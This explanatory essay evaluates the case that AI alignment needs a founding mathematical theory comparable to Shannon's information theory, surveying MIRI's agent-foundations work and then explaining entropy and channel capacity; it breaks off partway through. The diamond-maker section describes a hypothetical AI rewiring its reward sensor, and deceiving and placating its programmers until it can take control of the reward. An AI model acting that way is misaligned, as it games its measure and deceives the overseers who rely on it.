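# The Analogy with Information Theory and Other Founding Theories as a Case for Alignment Mathematics

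## The argument and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers argue that making very advanced AI safe requires a mathematical theory of agency, which nobody yet has. Their main evidence is historical. Engineers ran telegraphs and telephones for decades without an exact measure of information, or a way to calculate how much of it a noisy line could carry, until Claude Shannon published his information theory in 1948. Alan Turing gave computing its theory in 1936, before general-purpose computers existed. These researchers think AI is now roughly where communication was before Shannon, and that mathematicians are the people who could change that. A founding theory, in this sense, consists of an exact mathematical definition of a field's central concept and proofs of what people can and cannot do with it.

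### The terms

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used a stricter definition in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, calling a smarter-than-human system "aligned" only if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They saw three difficulties in building such a system: getting it to reliably pursue whatever goals its designers give it, stating beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that it cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the mathematics concerns the first difficulty, reliability, where they thought researchers could start on the most questions immediately.

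An agent is a system that acts to bring about goals based on some model of the world, and agency is the property of being one. A person is an agent. A chess program is an agent in a narrow sense, since it has a goal (checkmate) and a model (the rules and the position), and chooses its moves by what the model predicts. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit seeks a theory of agents made up of other agents, and would also count a corporation as an agent wherever treating it as having beliefs and aims helps to predict its behavior.

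Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general, whatever they are made of. It looks odd from outside because it studies something in the real world with almost no experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says he spends his working days reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He says the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks building one to see what happens would be far too dangerous.

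The programme began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such a system would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to that problem. According to MIRI's history, its research focused on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, with more engineering-heavy work alongside it from 2017. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that their existing lines of research would produce results in time. In a 2024 strategy update MIRI put policy and communications first, and it now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

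Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Developers choose a large neural network's structure, its training data and a measure of success. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters in small steps until it scores well. No one designs the reasoning that results, and it is hard to work out from the parameters. A theory of agents would therefore have to apply to such systems.

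### The five premises

Assembled from its main statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some fields became reliable once a founding theory defined their central notion.
2. People can make such a theory before the technology that it serves exists.
3. Alignment cannot rely on trial and error, or on rough measures of what people want.
4. Agency is a notion that admits a founding theory.
5. The theory would apply to the AI that companies actually build, and would come in time.

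The conclusion is that mathematicians should work on the theory now.

Historical evidence can show what founding theories did for their fields and when they appeared. It is much less useful for judging whether engineers can make AI safe by testing it, and past successes alone cannot show that agency resembles information or computation. A reader could accept everything about Shannon and Turing and still reject the conclusion, or share the worry about testing but think the remedy lies outside mathematics.

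Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in *MIRI's Approach*, treats probability theory as the closest parallel to MIRI's work, closer than Shannon's or Turing's. For hundreds of years, philosophers and mathematicians ran into paradoxes when they tried to formalise their intuitions about uncertainty, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others put the subject on firm foundations. Soares concedes that researchers could probably have taken neural networks quite far without this theory, inventing half-formed substitutes as they went. But they would have had trouble stating the conditions under which an algorithm works or proving bounds on its errors, and they could not have checked for things a system can never learn because it gave them a probability of zero at the start. The reliability that the theory provides is therefore largely knowing when a method will fail. Kulveit makes the same point with game theory.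 Before John von Neumann and others formalised conflict and cooperation, people's understanding of them was scattered across military manuals, gambling theory, board games and ethical treatises, and few would have guessed that one piece of mathematics could cover them all.

MIRI claims that humanity predicts technology badly but has a "reasonably good track record" of laying theoretical foundations decades ahead when it tries. Its main examples are Turing and Alonzo Church. Altair adds quantum computing, where much of the theory came before the machines, and supposes that people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out the general nature of computation if they had thought the world depended on it. None of them claims that theory always comes first, and Soares and Fallenstein say that application has often preceded it. They argue that where mistakes can kill people, certain insights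 must not be left until afterwards.

Testing a system can fail to reveal how it might reach its goal. The standard example is an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates natural selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One solution didn't use the board's capacitors, which human designers consider essential to an oscillator. Instead, it used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI observes that a test on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. A system more capable than its designers could find even stranger ways to reach its goal, and people might not get the chance to correct its first failure.

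Soares and Fallenstein still consider testing essential, but they also want a "formal understanding", which means knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. They accept that the second question has to wait for the actual machines, but say the first is theoretical and can be studied today.

Rough measures are a problem because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a stand-in measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* applies the law to the most obvious plan for alignment, in which people label outcomes good or bad and developers train an AI to produce the good ones. People sometimes label a bad outcome good because it looks good, and training then favours outcomes that look good. With a weak system, the gap between looking good and being good is small.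 Wentworth imagines that strong optimisation pressure, meaning a search or training process that pushes very hard on its measure, would produce a world that only looks good.

The most speculative part of the argument is the claim that agency has an exact theory waiting to be found. Its supporters base this claim on an analogy with computation, which is the same thing whether it happens in silicon, in gears or on paper. Altair thinks agents are like this too, but admits that researchers are not sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is a partial model to build on. It is a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare such an agent to a man playing a video game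 who can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, has no clean boundary for inputs and outputs, and may alter itself. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand this kind of agent as well as they understand the gamer, but say they do not yet.

The last premise claims that the theory will apply to the machines people build and that it will be ready in time. Either claim could fail without the other, since a correct theory might arrive after the machines, or arrive early and describe some other kind of machine. For the first claim, MIRI again argues from probability theory, which helps with any algorithm that has to manage uncertainty, however it works inside, even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. By the same reasoning, questions that would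 stay unsolved even if the task were much easier should matter for any design. On the second claim, Soares and Fallenstein expected the work to help whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred. They accepted the risk that early work would prove irrelevant because they judged the risk of making no preparations to be substantially larger, and so issued their "call to arms". Altair hopes agent foundations will have roughly as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once had.

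### Three meanings of "we need a Shannon"

Someone who says that alignment needs its Shannon may be asking for an exact definition, a theorem about limits, or a proof that something is possible. These are easy to confuse because Shannon supplied all three.

Shannon defined mutual information as the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so "this device leaks nothing" has a precise meaning. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth calls for equally precise definitions of optimisation, goals, world models and several other components of agency. He suggests that with an exact definition of a goal, one could inspect a trained system for a goal very different from the one its makers had in mind. People still attempt such definitions with Shannon explicitly as the model. Qian's *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value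 as the rate at which an agent turns a physical resource into progress towards its goal, then adds an axiom of scale invariance. The axiom leads to a Cauchy functional equation. In the form f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), such an equation has only multiples of the logarithm as continuous solutions, so value is a weighted sum of logarithms.

Channel capacity, by contrast, is a limit. It is the highest rate at which any code can send messages over a noisy channel with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked for results of this type in its Alignment Project, which lists impossibility results among what learning theory could contribute, along with indicators that predict failure and new algorithms.

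Chess is the example used for possibility. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No real computer could finish that search, and a program able to beat the human world champion was still more than four decades away. But Shannon had solved the problem in principle, meaning that his procedure would work with unlimited computing power. MIRI asks for the equivalent in alignment with a deliberately silly task, which is to write a program that would make a Jupiter-sized computer fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The known brute-force methods treat each hypothesis about the world as a black box that predicts observations, so the program cannot look inside a hypothesis to find the carbon atoms and count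 the diamond.

Meeting one of these requests may do nothing to meet the others. Shannon's chess procedure did not establish an upper limit on how well a machine could play at three minutes a move. An exact definition of "goal" might let engineers search a network for goals without helping them train the right one into it. A theorem about limits could even show that some promising way of supervising AI cannot work.

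### What an argument from analogy can establish

The step from Shannon and Turing to alignment is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form, in which two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has a further feature, and so the second plausibly has that feature or something like it. Here the first is communication and computing, the second is alignment, and the further feature is a founding theory that made engineering reliable.

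An argument by analogy can establish only that its conclusion "plausibly" holds. This can mean that the similarities make the conclusion more probable, or only that they make it worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electrical fluid, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to test this. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the earth does, and thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they also have inhabitants. Both men used the same pattern of reasoning, and both conclusions had to be checked by observation.

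Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies contains a sharper test, under which the argument fails if the second case is known to lack properties or causes that were essential in the first. If Shannon's theory succeeded because of a particular feature of communication, and agency lacks that feature, the inference fails however many other features the two share. Ignorance of either case also weakens an analogy, and one of the cases here is a kind of machine that researchers hope to understand before it exists.

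How close the analogy must be also depends on the conclusion. Arguing that alignment is impossible without a founding theory requires a much closer analogy than arguing that some mathematicians should look into the subject, yet people often cite the same historical cases for both.

An analogy can also steer a research programme for years, regardless of what it proves. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched spectral lines for the patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory eventually gave an entirely different explanation. The search was still of some use, because the new discoveries stood out from what the analogy had led physicists to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers keep producing data that conform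 to it.

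## How the argument was made, from 2013 to 2018

### Causality as the model

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a short essay that uses the study of causality as its model. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it was impossible, and others thought it required experiments. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causal relations from a dataset in seconds.

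A garden sprinkler shows roughly how this can work. Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler on random days. Over many days, the sprinkler is uncorrelated with rain, though both are correlated with wet grass. If wet grass helped cause rain, the sprinkler would be correlated with rain too, because it wets the grass. It isn't, so we can conclude without an experiment that wet grass doesn't cause rain, unless two influences happen to cancel exactly. Pearl's probabilistic graphical models turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. They are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with rules for what each diagram implies about the data.

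Muehlhauser expected the problems of "Friendly AI", MIRI's term at the time for AI that is and stays beneficial, to move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering in the same way. He thought some were already partway along. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every computer program that might have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. The mathematics was finished, but engineers could use only approximations of it, and only for very limited purposes. Participants in MIRI's workshops had also apparently formalized most of Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate.

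Muehlhauser also warned that although people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, they are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Some very sophisticated thinkers had mistaken Solomonoff induction for a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience. One omission, which Soares and Fallenstein describe in their research agenda, is that Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, treats the predictor as separate from the world it has to predict. Muehlhauser thought a philosophical mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AI, and he repeated Nick Bostrom's description of the work as "philosophy with a deadline".

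Causality is a single success, and it took centuries. Without a count of the philosophical questions that never became mathematics, the essay gives no idea of the odds. The warning also casts doubt on the premise that a theory of agency would apply to real AI, because a theory can be rigorous and widely admired and still lack the feature that matters.

### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

Two years later Soares explained in *MIRI's Approach* how the institute chose its problems. Researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler, for instance if they had unlimited computing power. They kept a problem only if they could do productive mathematics on it straight away, ordinary AI research was unlikely to deal with it, and they could not safely leave it to a machine. Soares considered these filters uncontroversial, but he felt he had to defend the claim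 that work on such artificial questions would help with real machines. Chess was one of his main examples.

Edgar Allan Poe, who knew stagecraft, correctly concluded in an 1836 essay that someone was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He also argued that a machine could not play chess. Charles Babbage's calculating machine followed fixed steps, which wheels and gears can reproduce. In chess, Poe argued, no move has to follow from the one before, and even if it did, the opponent's choices would interrupt the sequence. In the wiki article *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky calls this argument entirely wrong but amazingly sophisticated for its time, since Poe had identified the multiplication of possible moves that makes chess hard to compute.

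Poe lacked the idea of search. A machine doesn't need one move to follow from another if it can examine all of them. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the procedure, now called minimax. The machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

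In an example position near the end of a game, White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the game is then over. A White win scores +1, a draw 0 and a Black win −1.

| White's move | Outcomes of Black's two replies | Outcome if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 or +1 | 0 |
| C | −1 or 0 | −1 |

Black wants the lowest number, so each of White's moves is worth the smaller of its two outcomes. White wants the highest of those and plays B, which guarantees a draw. Move A would win against a careless opponent, but White cannot count on one. A longer game is evaluated the same way, by alternating minimum and maximum from the last move back to the first.

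The rules force every game to end eventually, so in principle the method plays perfect chess, but in practice the search would take far too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and 40 moves by each give about 10^120 lines of play. He calculated that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the arithmetic gives about 10^106. He therefore proposed searching only a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions were. His rough formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of moves available. The machine then applies minimax to these estimates. In his small example, Black's best replies leave White's three moves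 worth +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first.

Soares counts another 46 years to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky counts 47, because Deep Blue won the match in 1997. Deep Blue didn't search the whole tree either, and it needed several ideas that Shannon did not have. But it still used trees and backtracking, and Soares argues that a programmer with only Poe's understanding could not have made a start, however fast the hardware. He sees something similar in AI. DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which gave a theoretical framework for learning from reward in principle, as one of four signs that it was time to work on general AI.

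Shannon's own paper complicates the chess story. He credited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory with the result that every position is a forced win for one side or a draw, and he treated perfect play in a few paragraphs before turning to his main subject, a program that could play "tolerably good" chess. He did criticise Poe, but for a different mistake. Poe had argued that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would always win. To explain why Shannon found the solution and Poe did not, Yudkowsky points to the work on computation that Turing, Church and others did in between. The foundations of computer chess therefore came from game theory and the theory of computation, neither of which was developed for chess machines.

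Shannon also explained that chess was a good place to start because the problem is "sharply defined" in its allowed moves and in its goal, checkmate. Alignment has neither a fixed list of moves nor an exact statement of the goal, and under the test for analogies derived from Mary Hesse, lacking such an important feature counts heavily against the analogy. Soares could answer that he wants mathematicians to supply the missing definitions. But then the chess case shows how to proceed once the definitions exist, and gives little reason to expect that anyone will find them.

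### The diamond maker

Soares thought that alignment researchers in 2015 were still in Poe's position. His example was a program for a Jupiter-sized computer that would make diamond, defined as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The computer has internet access, robotic factories and laboratories, and the exercise assumes that nobody objects to what it takes apart to get the carbon.

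In one thought experiment, an indestructible box displays a picture, asks questions about it, waits for answers and scores their accuracy. A program could do this task by brute force. It treats every Turing machine up to some size, in effect every possible computer program up to that size, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards hypotheses that conflict with what the box has done so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain. Then it takes whatever action they predict will bring the highest score. How a hypothesis arrives at its prediction makes no difference. With enough computing power, this method would answer questions about pictures or conversations, and roughly speaking it solves any problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward.

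A program told to maximise the reading on a box that measures diamond could do so by tampering with the box. Suppose that running the factories as intended would bring the reading to a million tonnes, while prising the box open and rewiring it would bring the reading to the largest number the display can show. An exhaustive search finds both plans and selects the rewiring, which makes no diamond. More computing power doesn't help, since a weaker search might have missed the rewiring plan. Adding a penalty for tampering doesn't help much either. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a capable system under such a penalty would have reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it could safely take control of the reward.

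The other way is to define the goal as diamond itself. The program must then model the world, predict what each plan would do to it, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. The method for the box fails at the ranking step, because its hypotheses are opaque and nothing in them is labelled as a carbon atom.

A programmer might require an AI system to model the world in terms of atoms, and write its goal in those terms. A good enough scientist, human or artificial, eventually finds that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and then that quantum mechanics describes those particles. The goal has to keep its meaning through each of these changes. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. People seem to cope by starting with everyday things, such as rocks and other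 people, and working towards atoms and quantum fields without ever being sure they have reached the most basic level. Soares knew of no way to write this process as an algorithm, even for a computer of unlimited size.

The diamond example depends much less on history than the chess story does, because it identifies a particular step that could not be carried out with the theory of 2015, and a reader can check the reasoning without believing anything about Shannon. But a commenter on *MIRI's Approach* suspected that the assumption of unlimited computing power had created the puzzle. A system with unlimited power can replace all its models with a single true one, and then has to find "carbon" again inside it. A limited system would keep several models and switch between them, so it would have to keep "carbon" in one connected to the right arrangement of particles in another. The commenter thought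 AI developers would have to solve that problem to build general AI at all, and that experiments were the best way to solve it. If so, the problem is real but fails Soares's own filter, which excludes problems that ordinary research will solve. Other commenters took the objection further and pointed to neural networks.

### The same method applied to decisions

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, asked what it means to make a good decision, again ignoring limits on computing power. The usual answer is to list the available actions, work out the expected result of each and take the best. But a machine running a fixed program will take only one of those actions. To evaluate the others, someone has to say what would have happened if the program had done something it was never going to do.

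Evidential decision theory, one standard proposal, judges an action by the outcome expected given that the agent has taken it. Soares and Fallenstein test it on an AI that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is coming. She sends a message demanding $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this. On receiving it, the AI reasons that paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is one and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether the scandal happens.

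An AI with a policy of paying gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million otherwise, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An AI that refuses loses $150 million 0.4% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of $0.6 million.

Causal decision theory is the academic standard, and its usual formal version relies on Pearl's causal diagrams. The theorist cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and follows the remaining arrows to the consequences. Suppose a blackmailer plants a virus that will cost an AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and plants it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper, so causal decision theory recommends it. The blackmailer predicts this, and the AI becomes a target. An AI that was certain to refuse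 would never have faced the demand. The connection between the AI's program and the blackmailer's prediction is logical, and a causal diagram doesn't contain it. In Soares and Fallenstein's view, Muehlhauser's success story is therefore incomplete for agents that others can predict.

Not everyone accepts this verdict, and many decision theorists hold that betraying an exact copy of oneself is rational in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, which raises the same issue. Whether there is a gap is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Soares and Fallenstein also proposed a fallback in case no satisfactory theory exists, or someone builds smarter-than-human AI before anyone finds one. The AI would work out which decision theory people would have wanted given more time to think. But people would first have to trust the AI with that decision, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted that existing theory was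 good enough even for this.

### Rockets without Newton

In October 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither Newtonian mechanics nor calculus. Beth works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot could aim a spaceplane at the Moon, go up and correct the course on the way. Beth cannot prove that this would fail, but she worries that nobody can describe any path from the Earth to the Moon, and that steering fins may stop working once a craft is high enough.

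Alfonso thinks the institute's research looks irrelevant. One project asks how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. Beth doesn't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but she thinks that anyone who could plot a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it alarms her that her colleagues can't solve it. Newton's mechanics solves it in one line. The ball keeps a constant height when gravity supplies exactly the acceleration that circular motion requires, so v²/R = g, where v is the ball's speed, R is the Earth's radius and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a radius of 6,371 kilometres, the speed is about 7.9 kilometres per second. In another project, on "logical undiscreteness", Beth's colleagues are inventing calculus as they try to get from changing accelerations to changing positions by adding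 up more and more ever-smaller vectors.

The cannonball stands for a real MIRI problem, which Yudkowsky explains in *Unbounded analysis*. An agent that can rewrite itself should approve a new version only if that version will keep its goals, and researchers wanted to find the simplest case in which this works. Yudkowsky warns that an idealised version of the problem can easily leave out the difficulty. For example, an agent that can simulate its successor exactly can check what the successor will do, but it has to be larger than the successor, so no agent could approve a more powerful version of itself. He also admits that some mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed because nobody can run a program that needs impossible amounts of computing power. Work on this problem remained theoretical for roughly nine years.

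Alfonso complains that mathematicians want certainty when the real world includes things like rain. Beth replies that the mathematics is meant to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%. She says a proof that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum guarantees nothing about a real launch, but engineers could add steering jets to that design and have some chance. Even for an idea that seems completely solid, she would put the chance of success no higher than about 85%. Soares had used rockets to make a similar point at the end of 2015 in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, suggesting that plotting a course to the Moon may need a body of theory that getting off the ground does not.

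The dialogue explains very well what MIRI thought it was doing, but it is weak evidence, because every reader already knows that Alfonso is wrong about the Moon, and the open question is whether AI researchers are in his position. The real history also differs from the fictional one, since rocket engineers inherited their mechanics from Newton, who published it in 1687 largely to account for the motions of the heavens. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later reply, grants that Newtonian mechanics is useful for a Moon landing but adds that it wasn't sufficient. Astrodynamics, the theory of spacecraft orbits, only really developed from the 1930s, and many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theoretical ones.

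### Deconfusion

Later in 2018, Nate Soares and other MIRI staff named the aim of this work "deconfusion". Someone who is deconfused about a subject can think about it without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that most of the institute's efforts would strike her as inane if she didn't have this concept.

Soares's first example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor defined two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Pairing 1 with 9, 2 with 10 and so on shows that there are as many whole numbers from 9 upwards as from 1 upwards, so eight extra members make no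 difference to the size. Subtracting an infinite size from itself has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 is not allowed. Soares was not Cantor's equal, but by the age of twenty he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned Cantor's concepts.

His other main example comes from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read his work and, according to Soares, expressed it in three lines. This account is somewhat simplified, since Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside reduced to the familiar four in the 1880s. Soares believes that once someone has formalised intuitions like Faraday's, researchers can pass them on accurately and the field can grow quickly.

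Soares gave an example of his own remaining confusion. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo seem to pose no risk of trying to take over the world, however much computing power they get, partly because they reason only about a board. Some of the difficulties of alignment appear only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, though much of the model is false, while a chess program with a perfect model of the board is not. He took his inability to define the difference as a sign that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

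Soares notes in a parenthesis that most of MIRI's staff did not think solutions to alignment would compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. This matters for the claim that agency has a founding theory, because Maxwell's equations are impressive for covering so many phenomena with so little mathematics. A theory of alignment that ran to hundreds of pages might still be correct and useful, but it would be much harder to teach, and Soares admires short theories in large part because they spread quickly.

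MIRI also used the physics story as one reason for keeping most new results private by default. It argued that Faraday's journals are of little use to most scientists, who can wait for Maxwell's equations. But Soares's own account says that Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. The history could equally support publishing rough notes, in case the person able to condense them works outside MIRI.

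Soares expected that engineers could build intelligent systems by trial and error, much as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding what it was doing. He thought they would lack only the ability to choose what the system aims at. In the chess and rocket stories, by contrast, people without the theory fail to build the thing at all. Poe's machine never plays, and Alfonso's spaceplane never arrives. Of all his comparisons, the one with probability theory in *MIRI's Approach* fits his view of AI best, since he granted there that neural network researchers could have got quite far without the theory.

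### Which Shannon

The 2015 essay cites Shannon for his chess paper and makes no use of information theory. In the research agenda, too, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the kind of foundations Shannon had given computer chess. They were asking for a solution in principle, which engineers would then try to approximate.

It is hard to establish who first compared a theory of agency with information theory itself. John Wentworth did so explicitly in *Why Agent Foundations?* (March 2022), using mutual information as his example of a definition that holds up under optimisation pressure. That definition applies to any device, whoever designed it, unlike Shannon's chess procedure, which requires rules and a goal that are already exact.

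## What Shannon's theory gave to communication

### Before 1948

By 1948 engineers had been sending telegrams for about a century. They also had working telephones, radio, television and radar, and some theory of communication. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973), a former colleague of Shannon's at Bell Telephone Laboratories, picks out the parts of that theory that mattered most in hindsight. He warns that it is easy to read into the earlier work a generality that came only later.

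In 1924 Harry Nyquist in the United States and Karl Küpfmüller in Germany showed that sending telegraph signals at a given speed takes a certain bandwidth, or range of frequencies. In 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible symbols. On a teletype machine with 32 symbols, each symbol carries 5 bits, because 32 is 2^5. A pair of symbols has 1,024 possible combinations and carries 10 bits, so information adds up as messages get longer. Pierce says that Hartley's idea, though it looks modern, did little to solve the field's hard problems. His measure treated all symbols as equally likely and left out noise.

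One of those problems came from radio. In 1936 Edwin Armstrong reported that frequency modulation resists noise better if it uses more bandwidth than the signal seems to need. Three years later Homer Dudley described the vocoder, which transmits speech in less bandwidth than the speech itself occupies. It sends a few slowly changing control signals to a machine that imitates the speaker at the other end. Both inventions worked, but nobody had a general account of what an engineer gained or lost by changing the bandwidth.

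*The Essential Message* (Guizzo, 2003) describes engineers before Shannon as designing equipment without knowing the physical limits on its performance. They usually dealt with noise by transmitting with more power or repeating the message.

### Information as choice

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) began by setting aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone company builds its lines before it knows what callers will say, so the lines have to work for every message a caller might choose. The engineer needs to know only which messages are possible and how likely each one is. A machine that prints the digits of π produces no information in this sense, because the next digit is always certain and the receiver could get it from a copy of the machine without using the line.

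Shannon measured the uncertainty about a choice by its entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Shannon gives the example of a source that produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. Hartley's measure would give 2 bits, since there are four letters. An engineer can achieve the lower figure by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. A thousand letters then take 1,750 binary digits on average instead of 2,000. Shannon proved that no code can average fewer binary digits per letter than the entropy, and that for any source of the kind he considered, some code comes as close to it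 as one likes.

He also showed that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when one choice is split into two successive choices. But he added that the theory did not need this derivation, which only made the definition more plausible, and that the real justification lay in the definition's implications. Qian's definition of value also comes from axioms, and its implications would have to justify it too.

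Because Shannon's theory leaves out meaning, a page of random letters has a higher entropy than a page of English, though most people would find the English more informative. Warren Weaver, who wrote part of the book version of Shannon's paper, separated three problems: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning affects conduct in the desired way. Pierce notes that Shannon's work dealt with the first, although Weaver argued that it mattered for the others too. Alignment looks more like the second and third problems. What people mean by an instruction is a large part of what an AI system has to get right, so a theorist of alignment may not be able to leave out meaning as Shannon did.

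### Noise and capacity

Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and noise flips 1 in 100 of them. The line transmits less than 990 bits of information per second, even though 990 of the digits arrive correctly. Shannon showed why counting correct digits overstates the rate by considering a line so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input. Half the digits would still be correct by chance, so counting them would give a rate of 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

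The mistake is to ignore the fact that the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty that remains about the input X once the receiver has seen the output Y. This remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y), and the difference is what textbooks now call mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the line with 1% errors, the remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so 919 bits of information get through per second. For the useless line, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit per digit, so no information gets through.

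How much gets through also depends on how the sender uses the line. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible use:

C = the maximum of I(X;Y) over all ways of choosing the input

If a channel flips each bit independently with probability 0.11, the sender does best by using 0 and 1 equally often, which makes H(X) equal to 1. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89), or about 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. The capacity is therefore about 0.5 bits per use, half that of a noiseless channel, even though 89% of the bits arrive intact.

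The obvious way to communicate over such a channel is to send each bit several times and let the receiver take the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong if noise flips two or three of them, which happens with probability 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4%. The rate, meaning the number of message bits per use of the channel, falls from 1 to 1/3.

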